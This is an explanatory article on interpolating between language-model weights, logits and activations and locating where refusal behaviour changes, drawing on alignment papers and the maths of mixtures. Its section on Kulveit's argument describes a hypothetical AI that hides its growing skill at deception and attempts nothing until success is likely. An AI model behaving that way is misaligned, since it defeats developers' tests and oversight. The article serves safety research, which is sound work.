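# Interpolation between language-model configurations and where behaviour changes

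## Configurations, paths and behaviour scores

Interpolation between language-model configurations means moving in small steps from one version or setting of a language model to another, and measuring how its behaviour changes along the way. Researchers do this by blending the long lists of numbers from which the model computes its text, then observing where the text changes. They can't blend the text itself, because no sentence lies 40% of the way from an answer to a refusal.

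Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models discusses a user who asks, "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" Most people who send that message are probably curious or worried about an accident, and the facts are easy to find, so Anthropic thinks it is probably fine for Claude to explain which products not to mix. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about giving step-by-step instructions for making such gases. Another developer might choose a different policy. Suppose model A answers the question with a short list of products to keep apart, and model B replies that it cannot help.

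*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of this difference between two of the company's models. Given a technical question about igniting firework materials, o3 answered in full, while GPT-5 declined the specifics and offered general guidance. But o3 refused when asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. So changing either the model or the prompt alone can change the behaviour.

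### From prompt to text

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Each token has an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it at the model's input.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a running sum. At each position in the prompt, a layer adds a contribution from its attention block to the vector it receives. The attention block draws in information from the tokens up to that point. The layer then adds a contribution from its feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. By the end, the vector at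 "gas" also carries information about "household" and "dangerous". The vectors the model computes along the way are called its activations.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This yields a raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding, for example, always picks the most probable one. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of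 its tokens, each given everything before it.

An ordinary transformer computes probabilities from embeddings using only continuous operations, so a small enough change in an embedding, an activation or a weight makes only a small change in the probabilities. The discrete steps come before and after this computation, when the tokenizer turns the prompt into tokens and when the decoding rule picks a token. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because a gating network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and its selection can switch abruptly.

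### Weights and training

The matrices in all these steps hold the model's weights, often billions of numbers. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. It may well follow the household question with four more questions, as if the prompt came from a quiz.

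Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of requests paired with good replies. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank replies, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more replies that the second network scores highly.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests outright. According to Yuan and colleagues, it treats every prompt as either safe, so the model should comply fully, or unsafe, so it should refuse. The model can then err in either direction. Barolo warns that it may refuse legitimate research on sensitive subjects because the request resembles something from safety training. In the fireworks case, a model complied because the wording looked innocent.

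For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score for the reply itself, so a general answer that leaves out the dangerous specifics can still earn a high reward. Such replies fall between answering and refusing, so anyone locating the change from answering to refusing has to decide how to count them.

Fine-tuning, the general name for this kind of further training, usually doesn't change the model's architecture. A chat model and the base model it came from have matrices of the same shapes, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

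### Paths between configurations

A configuration is everything that determines how a model responds: its weights, prompt, decoding rule, and any edit to its activations. A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given an input. Anthropic uses the word in much the same sense when it suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the household question. Claude's way of responding has to serve all of them, so its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

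A path is a continuous family of configurations that joins a start point to an end point. The simplest path is a straight line:

x(λ) = (1 − λ)x₀ + λx₁

The endpoints x₀ and x₁ are two lists of numbers of the same length. The interpolation coefficient λ, which papers often call α, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the line between them. At λ = 0.25, the blend is three parts x₀ to one part x₁. Each point on the line equals x₀ + λ(x₁ − x₀), which is x₀ plus a fraction λ of the difference between the endpoints.

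The x can stand for the embeddings of two prompts, which researchers blend position by position. Only a finite set of embeddings belongs to actual tokens. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that a transformer also accepts the vectors between them, with no change to its architecture. Almost every point on a path between two prompts is therefore an input that no user could type.

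x can also be an activation. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), the researchers run a model on two prompts and record the activation after the first layer at the last position, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then replace that activation with A + α(B − A) and run the remaining layers, leaving the first layer's activations at other positions unchanged. Steering, which adds a chosen vector v to a model's activations at an adjustable strength α, follows the same formula with x₁ = x₀ + v.

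At the output, x can be two models' next-token logits, provided the models share a vocabulary. Interpolating these logits differs from averaging the models' probabilities because the softmax is not linear.

Finally, x can be the weights themselves. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, write the line between two published versions of one model as

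Θ(λ) = λΘ_T + (1 − λ)Θ_I

where Θ_I is an Instruct model that tends to reply briefly and Θ_T is a Thinking model that reasons at length before it answers. Blending weights demands more of the pair than blending outputs does. *ThinkSwitch* (2026), which works with the same kind of pair, requires a common architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and warns against expecting a blend of unrelated models to keep their behaviour. Two models from separate training runs can use the same position in a matrix for quite different purposes, and then the average of the two numbers serves neither. *ThinkSwitch* also departs from the straight line: it uses spherical interpolation, which follows an arc.

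The available paths between models A and B depend on where the models came from. A researcher can blend their weights if both are fine-tunes of the same base model. If they come from different companies, blending their outputs may be the only option, and even that requires matching vocabularies.

### Beyond the endpoint and in random directions

Interpolation keeps λ between 0 and 1. Extrapolation takes it above 1 and continues the line past x₁. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) proposes this for models that have gone through preference training. The method starts from the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) before that training, θ₀, and the checkpoint after it, θ₁. It assumes that a better-aligned model θ₂ exists further out on the same line, so that θ₁ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₂ for some γ between 0 and 1. Solving for θ₂ gives

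θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α = 1/γ − 1

The method doesn't require knowing γ in advance, because α can be tuned. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to two checkpoints from one training run to predict the weights that longer training would produce. Its coefficient β is measured from the earlier checkpoint, so β = 1.5 is the same point as α = 0.5 in the preference-training method and λ = 1.5 in the formula above. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, a prediction for step 900 needs β = 3, and any error in the estimated direction grows with β. A blend of two working models has a known model on either side, but a model past the endpoint has no known model beyond it to check against.

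A perturbation in a random direction needs only one model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, cover this case and interpolation with a single expression:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where S is a safety score. If d is the difference between two models' weights, the line leads from one to the other and traces the transition. If d is random, the line has no destination, and its use is to probe the surroundings of θ. Peng and colleagues rescale a random d so that, in each layer, it is as long as the layer's own weights. An α of 0.1 then means a change one tenth the size of the weights, whereas 0.1 on a line between two models means one tenth of the way to the other model. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights only slightly, so those can be steps of very different length, and a distance from one kind of plot does not carry over to the other.

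### Behaviour scores, crossings and flips

A behaviour score is a number that measures a behaviour at one configuration. For the household question, it could be the probability of refusal, which a researcher might estimate by sampling 200 replies and counting the refusals. The usual score for safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse, as judged by a grader. ASR therefore depends on the grader. Peng and colleagues search replies for stock refusal phrases, which is fast but also counts a reply as a refusal if it merely repeats such a phrase from the model's instructions. Other scores measure signals inside the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a refusal–compliance margin, which compares the signal for refusing with the signal for complying.

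Evaluating a score S along a path gives a curve, S(x(λ)). A threshold crossing is a point where the curve equals a chosen value. If the probability of refusal is 0.05 for model A and 0.95 for model B, and it varies continuously between them, then by the intermediate value theorem it crosses 0.5 at least once. The value 0.5 is a convention, and a stricter developer who picks 0.9 will find the crossing at a different point. *AsFT* (2025) uses a threshold to define a safety basin, a region of weights around a safety-trained model in which the model stays safe. A bounded change of weights along two random directions belongs to the basin if the score, typically the ASR, is at or below the threshold.

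A flip is a change in the category of the output, such as from answering to refusing, between nearby configurations. Under greedy decoding, the household question has only one reply at each λ. That reply might stay the same word for word over a long range of λ and then turn into a refusal, even though the probability of refusal has risen only from 0.49 to 0.51. It might also change where that probability is far from 0.5, because a refusal can open with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", which split the probability among them. Scores that count finished replies therefore jump too. Peng and colleagues use 80 test requests and deterministic decoding, so their ASR can move only in steps of 1.25 percentage points.

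### Reasons for tracing a path

One reason to test models along a path is to learn whether a safety behaviour is robust or would be lost after a small change to the weights. Model B may refuse the household question along with every model near it, or a slightly different model may answer it, and testing B alone doesn't show which. This matters because deployed weights change when customers fine-tune them or engineers store them at lower precision to save memory. Peng and colleagues interpret a sharp change in safety around a model to mean that a nearby version that is both safe and useful will be hard to find, while a flat stretch of the curve leaves more room. However, a line covers only one direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so stable behaviour along it doesn't show that the model is robust in the others.

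Researchers also want to know which internal change causes a difference in behaviour. Their standard tool is activation patching, which Ferrando and colleagues treat as a causal intervention. Researchers replace a component's value in one run with the value the same component computed in another run, then measure how much the output changes. In the example, they would run both models on the household question, copy one layer's activation from B into A, and check whether A now refuses. The two models must be closely related for the copy to make sense. *When Safety Routing Breaks* patches in this way between a safety-trained checkpoint and the same checkpoint after further fine-tuning on harmless data. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) patches the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens between a base model and its fine-tune.

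As a path, a patch moves one component from λ = 0 to λ = 1 in a single jump and leaves the rest at 0. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for a patch and hide its effect, and that artificial values, such as zeros or noise, can push a model away from the activations it normally computes. Blends can have the second problem too, since the midpoint of two activations may be a vector that no prompt would produce.

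Other work selects points on the path to use. Yang and colleagues pick a separate λ for each question, so that easy questions get a blend nearer the Instruct model and hard ones a blend nearer the Thinking model. *OckBench* (2025), a study of how efficiently models reason, tests values of λ from 0 to 1 on such a pair and uses 0.6 for all questions. A developer might want a blend of models A and B that answers the household question but refuses the request for step-by-step instructions. Suppose A answers both and B refuses both. If refusal of the instructions request begins at λ = 0.3 and refusal of the household question begins only at 0.7, any blend between those values works. If refusal of the household question begins first, no blend on the line between A and B works.

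## Mixing two policies: what continuity guarantees

The simplest path joins two policies that can only refuse or answer the household question. Suppose this time that model A refuses with probability 0.001 and model B with probability 0.9. The two standard ways to blend them produce policies that start refusing at different points between A and B.

### Arithmetic and geometric mixtures

The arithmetic mixture averages the probabilities of each reply y:

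p_λ(y) = (1 − λ)p₀(y) + λp₁(y)

When sampling from the mixture, each reply comes from B with probability λ and from A otherwise. The refusal probability is 0.001 + 0.899λ, which reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.499/0.899 ≈ 0.56.

The geometric mixture multiplies instead:

p_λ(y) = p₀(y)^(1−λ) · p₁(y)^λ / Z_λ

Z_λ is the sum of the numerators over all replies, so the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of log-probabilities. A token's logit is its log-probability plus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary, so interpolating two models' logits and then applying the softmax produces exactly this mixture over next tokens. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) starts from the same identity.

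With two replies, Z_λ cancels from the log-odds of refusing, log(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds are linear in λ along the geometric path. They are −6.91 for A and 2.20 for B, which gives −6.91 + 9.10λ. The odds are even when this equals zero, at λ = 6.91/9.10 ≈ 0.76.

| λ | Refusal probability, arithmetic | Refusal probability, geometric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.010 |
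| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.087 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

So where the crossing happens depends on the path as well as on the endpoints. B's refusals take over about halfway in one blend of A and B but not in the other.

The geometric crossing is also more sensitive to the probabilities of rare events. If A refused once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, the arithmetic crossing would stay at 0.56, while the geometric one would move to 0.86. A sample of 200 replies from A would usually contain no refusals in either case, so predicting the geometric crossing requires the model's actual probabilities.

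If A's refusal probability were exactly zero, the geometric mixture's refusal probability would be zero at every λ below 1 and jump to 0.9 at λ = 1. A softmax over finite logits never gives a probability of exactly zero, but sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens set those tokens' probabilities to zero.

### The intermediate value theorem

Let S be a continuous function of λ on the interval from 0 to 1, and let c be any number between S(0) and S(1). The intermediate value theorem guarantees at least one λ* in the interval with S(λ*) = c. To prove this when S(0) < c < S(1), let λ* be the least upper bound of the points where S is below c. If S(λ*) were less than c, then by continuity S would also be below c slightly to the right of λ*, so λ* would not be an upper bound. If S(λ*) were greater than c, S would also be above c slightly to the left, so λ* would not be the least upper bound.

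Let S be the refusal probability and c be 0.5. On both mixtures, S varies continuously from 0.001 to 0.9, so each path contains a blend that refuses exactly half the time. The theorem guarantees only that such a blend exists.

Continuity doesn't limit the number of crossings. A refusal probability that rises from 0.1 to 0.8, falls to 0.2 and rises again to 0.9 crosses 0.5 three times. If the endpoints are on opposite sides of the threshold and the curve passes cleanly through it each time, the number of crossings is odd, but it can be more than one. A curve that crosses only once can still fall along the way, as when it goes from 0.1 to 0.4, down to 0.2 and up to 0.9. Neither repeated crossings nor falls can happen with the two-reply mixtures above, because both formulas only rise with λ.

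If both endpoints lie on the same side of the threshold, the theorem doesn't apply, and the curve may or may not cross it. With three possible replies, it can cross. Suppose A answers with probability 0.60, gives a partial answer with probability 0.39 and refuses with probability 0.01, while B has the probabilities of answering and refusing swapped. On the geometric path, the halfway blend gives partial answers 72% of the time, compared with 39% at either endpoint. The blend is a normalised product of the two models' probabilities, so it suppresses answering and refusing, each of which is very unlikely under one model, and shifts probability to the partial answer. Testing only A and B would not reveal this increase. Under the arithmetic mixture, the probability of a partial answer stays at 0.39 throughout.

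A benchmark's overall refusal rate can cross 0.5 without the majority response changing on any single prompt. Suppose that along some path the refusal probability rises from 0.55 to 1 for prompt X and from 0.05 to 0.45 for prompt Y. Their average rises from 0.30 to about 0.73, so it must cross 0.5, but neither prompt's probability does.

### Continuous and gradual

Continuity also puts no limit on how steep a curve can be. The function 1/(1 + exp(−1000(λ − 0.7))) is smooth, but it climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 while λ moves by less than 0.01. Anyone who tests it at intervals of 0.1 will see what looks like a jump.

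Ruling this out requires a bound on the slope. If S never changes faster than L per unit of λ, a property called Lipschitz continuity, then λ must change by at least 0.2/L for S to go from 0.4 to 0.6. For the example policies, L is 0.9 on the arithmetic path and 2.28 on the geometric one, so the minimum changes in λ are 0.22 and 0.09. For a path through a large network's inputs or weights, nobody knows L in advance, and it may be very large.

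Backour's experiments show how steeply a trained network's output can change. Backour blended the embeddings of three words with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, in proportions of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and asked the model for the colour of the result. Averaged over several such triples and rewordings of the question, the answer was 99.5% red. Backour also blended pairs of inputs and scored how well the final layer preserved the proportions, with 1 for a straight line and 0 for a hard step at the midpoint. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 0.63 for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.13 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Untrained networks with the same architectures scored 0.82 and 0.61, so most of the steepness comes from training.

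Repetition can steepen even a gentle curve. Backour considers a process that feeds the weight on one of two tokens, w, back into the next step. With u = 2w − 1 measuring the departure from an even split, the balanced version of the process is

u_{t+1} = tanh(L_t u_t / 2)

where L_t (unrelated to the slope bound L) measures how differently the two branches rank the next pair of tokens. Near an even split, each step multiplies u by L_t/2. If L_t stays at 4, ten steps multiply the slope at the midpoint by 1,024, and starting weights just above and just below one half end up near 0.98 and 0.02. After any finite number of steps, the outcome is still a continuous function of the starting weight. Only in the limit does it become a step. In rollouts of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, L_t stayed mostly above 2, where differences grow.

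### Which parts of a transformer are continuous

The mixtures of A and B are continuous in λ even if the networks themselves have jumps. The two models process the prompt separately, and λ is used only to combine their outputs, so p₀ and p₁ do not depend on λ. Jumps inside a network matter when λ changes the embeddings or the weights, because the change then passes through the whole network.

A chain of continuous functions is continuous, so it is enough to check the parts. Matrix multiplication consists of products and sums, which are continuous. Attention uses a softmax to weight earlier tokens, and the softmax varies smoothly with the scores. The activation functions in feed-forward blocks are continuous, though the commonly used ReLU has a corner at zero. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, which would fail for a vector of zeros, so implementations add a small constant to the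 denominator. The model's weights enter through the same products and sums as the embeddings, so the output is continuous in both.

Continuity extends to whole replies. The probability of a reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, and a maximum length makes the number of possible replies finite. The refusal probability is the sum of the probabilities of the replies that refuse, so it is continuous too. This argument assumes that the model samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it doesn't apply to greedy decoding.

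Expert routing breaks continuity earlier in the computation. Suppose a mixture-of-experts layer uses only the expert with the highest gating score, and the two leading scores are 0.501 and 0.499. A tiny change in the embedding can reverse their order, making the layer's output jump from one expert's result to the other's. If a layer combines the top two experts, a newly selected expert still enters with a weight well above zero, so the output also jumps, though by less. The refusal probability could therefore go from 0.45 to 0.55 without taking any value in between.

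Quantisation stores weights at low precision, which makes a path through weight space discontinuous. A 4-bit weight has at most 16 possible values, so as λ rises it stays at one value and then jumps to the next. If only the weights are rounded, the output still varies continuously with the embeddings, but rounding the activations removes that continuity too.

Computers round numbers, so no path that a researcher actually runs is strictly continuous, but a weaker result still holds. If neighbouring points on the path differ in score by at most ε, and the endpoints lie on opposite sides of c, then some point has a score within ε/2 of c. With ordinary rounding, ε is usually small, but a change of experts may make it large.

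### The geometric path and preference training

The geometric mixture has a further meaning in preference training. Developers start from a reference policy π_ref and a reward r(x, y) for reply y to prompt x, and look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, and the penalty discourages the model from sacrificing fluency and other abilities for reward.

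The best policy has a simple form. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Replacing β with β/λ gives an optimum proportional to π_ref · exp(λr/β), which is the same as π_ref^(1−λ) · π*^λ up to a constant. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* to prove that the optimal policies for all penalty strengths lie on one geometric path between the reference and a single aligned model. If A is the reference and B the optimum at strength β, the geometric blend at λ = 0.76 is the policy that ideal training would produce with a penalty 1.32 times as strong. The arithmetic path has no such interpretation.

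Zero probabilities can't cause the jump at λ = 1 in this setting. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, a 2026 paper, points out that KL-regularised alignment only reweights replies to which the base model already gives some probability. A reply with zero probability at the start therefore also has zero probability at the end.

The practical method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), interpolates the two models' logits at each token. Developers can try different values of β without a training run for each, but decoding takes about twice the usual time and memory. Liu and colleagues applied DeRa to two published versions of the chat model Zephyr-7b, from before and after preference training. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model listed steps at λ = 0. At λ = 1/6 the reply condemned crime but still gave a general overview, so whether it counts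 as a refusal depends on the grader. At λ = 1 the reply advised against the idea, and at λ = 10 it warned against it in text that was becoming incoherent.

They also retrained Zephyr at the penalty strength corresponding to λ = 0.5. The retrained model scored 30.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 36.5 before preference training and 12.7 for the original aligned model. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the corresponding scores were 54.7, 43.6 and 57.5. Halving λ kept about 80% of the TruthfulQA gain with 27% of the maths loss.

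In a summarisation task, DeRa and retrained models had similar win rates when another language model judged the comparisons. But as λ grew, they differed more in how often they gave the human-preferred summary in a pair the higher average log-probability per token. This second measure is the stricter test of whether the blend imitates retraining, and the widening gap is a reason for caution in treating large values of λ as weaker penalties.

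In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) later interpolated within a single model. They added a trainable copy of the bottom layer, ran the input with and without it, and mixed the two sets of logits with weight λ. When they trained the extra layer to reason briefly, the amount of reasoning changed most around λ = 0.5. When they trained it on human preferences, Llama3.1-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 3.6% at λ = 0 to 14.0% at 0.5 and 24.4% at 1.

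In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-7B's rating for the second turn of a conversation was 7.01 at λ = 0, 7.53 at 0.5 and 6.70 at 1. With a pass mark of 7.25, both endpoints fail and the blend passes, so testing only the endpoints can mislead. The rating fell further, to 5.58 at λ = 2, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to training data that contained only single-turn dialogues. *DeRaDiff*, a 2026 paper, extends decoding-time realignment to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

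### Mixing whole replies and mixing tokens

The result about penalty strengths applies to mixing over whole replies. DeRa mixes one token at a time instead, because computing Z over every possible reply is infeasible, and this can produce a different policy.

Suppose A and B each open with "Sorry" half the time and "Well" half the time. After "Sorry", both continue with the same refusal. After "Well", A lists the dangerous combinations with probability 0.99 and gives only a vague warning with probability 0.01, while B has these probabilities swapped. At λ = 0.5, token-by-token mixing leaves the first token at even odds, so the blend refuses half the time. In the whole-reply mixture, the refusal has weight 0.5, and each of the other two replies has weight 0.5 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05. After normalisation, this mixture refuses 83% of the time. The whole-reply mixture makes an opening less likely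 when A and B disagree about what follows it, whereas token-by-token mixing fixes the first token's probabilities without taking later disagreement into account.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, provide evidence on how much this matters in practice. They extend the geometric mixture to several policies, each trained from one reference on a different reward, and ask whether their product predicts the result of training on a combination of the rewards:

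π ∝ π_ref^(1−Σα_k) · Π π_k^(α_k)

They decode the product token by token. On maths problems, its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the model they trained on the combined reward, and its average reply length was within 15 tokens. The best single policy differed from that model by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length.

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that learns from the model's own samples. Across 32 other combined rewards, the product of policies trained with GRPO was always closer to the trained target than the reference was. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, this was true for only 13 of the 32, even though the product obtained similar rewards. Zephyr was trained with DPO, so its blends may score like a retrained model but have a different distribution over replies. Most of Hamidieh and colleagues' language experiments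 use a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and they have not tested how the method scales.

Arithmetic mixing also behaves differently when applied token by token. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) takes a weighted average of the next-token probabilities of a model with weak safety behaviour and a small safety-trained one. In the standard set-up, only the first six tokens are blended, and the less safe model finishes alone. The paper tests this with Llama-3.1-8B as the less safe model, counting refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, by searching for stock refusal phrases. The unmodified Llama model refused 17.5% of the requests. The blends refused 41.2% at a weight of 0.10 on the safe model, 81.0% at 0.25, 94.4% at 0.50 and 93.5% at 0.75.

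The refusal rate thus passes 50% between weights of 0.10 and 0.25. Choosing one of the two models at random for each reply could not produce that, because even if the safe model refused everything, a weight of 0.25 would give only about 38%. Some of the excess comes from other parts of the method, which explores three candidate replies and has a judge model choose the safest. At a weight of 0.50, a partner without safety training still brought refusals to 69.4%. The 17.5% figure comes from the weaker model alone, without the candidate replies or the judge, so it isn't the λ = 0 end of the same path, and the curve doesn't isolate the effect of the mixing weight.

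The far end also differs from the safe model, because the weaker model writes everything after the opening. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts spread a harmful request over several sentences, refusals rose only from 13.3% to 19.7% at a weight of 0.50. A maths model refused in its first few words but then gave the harmful answer, until Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens.

Whether the theorem guarantees a crossing can depend on the grader. When a judge model graded the AdvBench replies, the unmodified Llama scored 52.5% safe, largely because the judge counted incoherent text as harmless. That score puts both ends above 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds.

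### Kulveit's argument about AI progress

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI development in 2022. Kulveit distinguishes true discontinuities from curves that merely get very steep, and argues that many disagreements about AI safety come from different intuitions about which to expect. On the continuous view, there will be systems between today's and very powerful ones, including models that are somewhat deceptive and bad at it. Developers would then get more than one attempt at alignment, and could align a system of roughly their own ability and use it to help with its successor.

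In Kulveit's example, developers keep testing a large model for deception while they train it. The model can't go from hopeless at deception to lethally good in one training step, so at some point the developers have a clumsy deceiver to study.

The argument can be treated as an application of the intermediate value theorem, with skill at deception as the score and training as the path. Training moves in discrete steps, so the ε version applies, where ε is the largest change in skill between consecutive tests. If skill starts low and ends high, and ε is small, then for any level in between, some tested model has roughly that level of skill. This seems mathematically right to me, but it only covers skill at deception, which is different from conduct.

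Deceiving, seizing control and judging whether an attempt would succeed are separate abilities. A model that judges its chances well might attempt nothing while it is weak. Its skill at deceiving would then grow continuously, but its observed rate of deception would stay at zero until an attempt could succeed. Tests that draw out the skill could still detect it, but it would go unnoticed if evaluators only waited for a failed attempt.

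Another objection is that, even if abilities change continuously, in-between systems help only if useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones. Continuity does not guarantee this, because two abilities that change continuously can cross their thresholds in either order.

The sharpest dispute is about speed. One critic imagines a new learning algorithm that takes a model from random weights to a preschooler's level in one day and to superintelligence the next. This progress would be continuous, but developers would get almost none of the benefits of continuity. Kulveit replied that developers with fast enough oversight could notice the change and stop, and that a system able to learn so quickly would probably have had impressive predecessors. The critic expected a slower transition of a year or two, but thought that even this would be too short to solve hard safety problems and that competition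 would prevent a pause. They disagree about how fast capabilities would grow relative to how fast people can respond, which continuity doesn't determine.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their pessimism about alignment, question the choice of path. Soares noted that the developers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, took apart and rebuilt the design of its predecessor, AlphaGo, rather than just training it a little more. Kulveit answers that the jump looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of calendar time. Yudkowsky objects that someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards. To catch a clumsy deceiver, developers have to know beforehand which variable to measure.

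## From smooth probabilities to discrete text

If a blend of models A and B has a refusal probability of 0.31 on the household question, about 31% of its sampled replies will be refusals, but no single reply will be 31% of a refusal. Under greedy decoding, each λ gives exactly one text, so if A's text differs from B's, the text must change abruptly somewhere on the path, even if the probabilities change smoothly.

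To see why, suppose the text were a continuous function of λ. Texts form a discrete set, so continuity at a point would require the text to stay the same throughout some small interval around that point. Let λ* be the furthest λ can move from 0 with the text unchanged. The text is constant on a small interval around λ*, and that interval contains points with A's text. If λ* were less than 1, A's text would therefore continue past λ*, which contradicts the choice of λ*. A continuous function from an interval to a discrete set is therefore constant, and B's text would have to be the same as A's.

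The argument proves that at least one jump exists, but that jump could be as small as a change from "cannot" to "can't". A path may pass through dozens of wordings, and only some of the jumps between them change the category of the reply.

Random sampling from the full softmax has no such jump. Every token keeps some probability at every λ, so A's answer and B's refusal both remain possible along the whole path, and only their frequencies change. A flip exists only relative to a decoding rule or a threshold, and its location depends on that choice.

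### A three-token example

Suppose a reply is a single token that answers the household question, refuses it or asks the user to clarify. Along the path, the logits are 3 − 6λ for answering, −3 + 6λ for refusing and 1 for asking.

| λ | Answer | Refuse | Ask | Greedy reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.002 | 0.119 | answer |
| 0.33 | 0.474 | 0.062 | 0.464 | answer |
| 0.34 | 0.457 | 0.067 | 0.476 | ask |
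| 0.50 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 | ask |
| 0.66 | 0.067 | 0.457 | 0.476 | ask |
| 0.67 | 0.062 | 0.474 | 0.464 | refuse |
| 0.69 | 0.052 | 0.507 | 0.441 | refuse |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.879 | 0.119 | refuse |

Greedy decoding answers until 3 − 6λ falls to 1, at λ = 1/3. It then asks for clarification until −3 + 6λ rises to 1, at λ = 2/3, although it does so at neither endpoint. Between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.34, the greedy reply changes from an answer to a request for clarification, even though no probability changes by as much as 0.02.

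The refusal probability is only 0.47 when greedy decoding starts to refuse. It reaches 0.5 when the refusal token's weight, x = exp(6λ − 3), equals the combined weight of the other two tokens, 1/x + e. This gives x ≈ 3.05 and λ ≈ 0.69. The probability of answering falls below 0.5 much earlier, at λ ≈ 0.31. Four reasonable definitions of where the behaviour changes therefore give 0.31, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.69 for the same path.

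### Temperature, top-p and random seeds

Most deployed models sample, but often from altered probabilities. The temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax. Near λ = 2/3, the model mainly either refuses or asks, and the log-odds of refusing over asking are (6λ − 4)/T. At T = 0.1, the refusal probability rises from 1% to 99% as λ increases by about 0.15. At T = 0.01, the same rise takes an increase of about 0.015. The curve becomes a true step only in the limit as T approaches 0, which is greedy decoding. By convention, software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy.

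Top-p sampling does create jumps in the probabilities. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales what is left. With p = 0.9 in the example, the refusal token has probability zero until λ ≈ 0.39, where it enters the set and jumps to 0.10. At λ ≈ 0.61 the answer token drops out, and the refusal probability jumps from 0.37 to 0.42. It then reaches 0.5 at λ = 2/3, because only refusing and asking remain. A sampled refusal rate can therefore be discontinuous even if the network is smooth, and the intermediate value theorem no longer guarantees that the rate takes every value in between.

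Fixing the random seed brings back jumps in the text. A program samples by drawing a number r between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the token probabilities. Suppose it refuses whenever r is below the full refusal probability. The reply then becomes a refusal at λ ≈ 0.39 for r = 0.1, at λ ≈ 0.69 for r = 0.5 and at λ ≈ 0.90 for r = 0.8. The position of the jump depends on the seed, and the smooth curve gives the share of seeds that produce a refusal at each λ.

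### Long answers and apparent jumps

Some scores require every token of an answer to be right, so a small increase in per-token probability can raise the score a lot. If an answer has 100 tokens and each is right independently with probability 0.97, the whole answer is right about 5% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 37%, and at 0.999 it is 90%.

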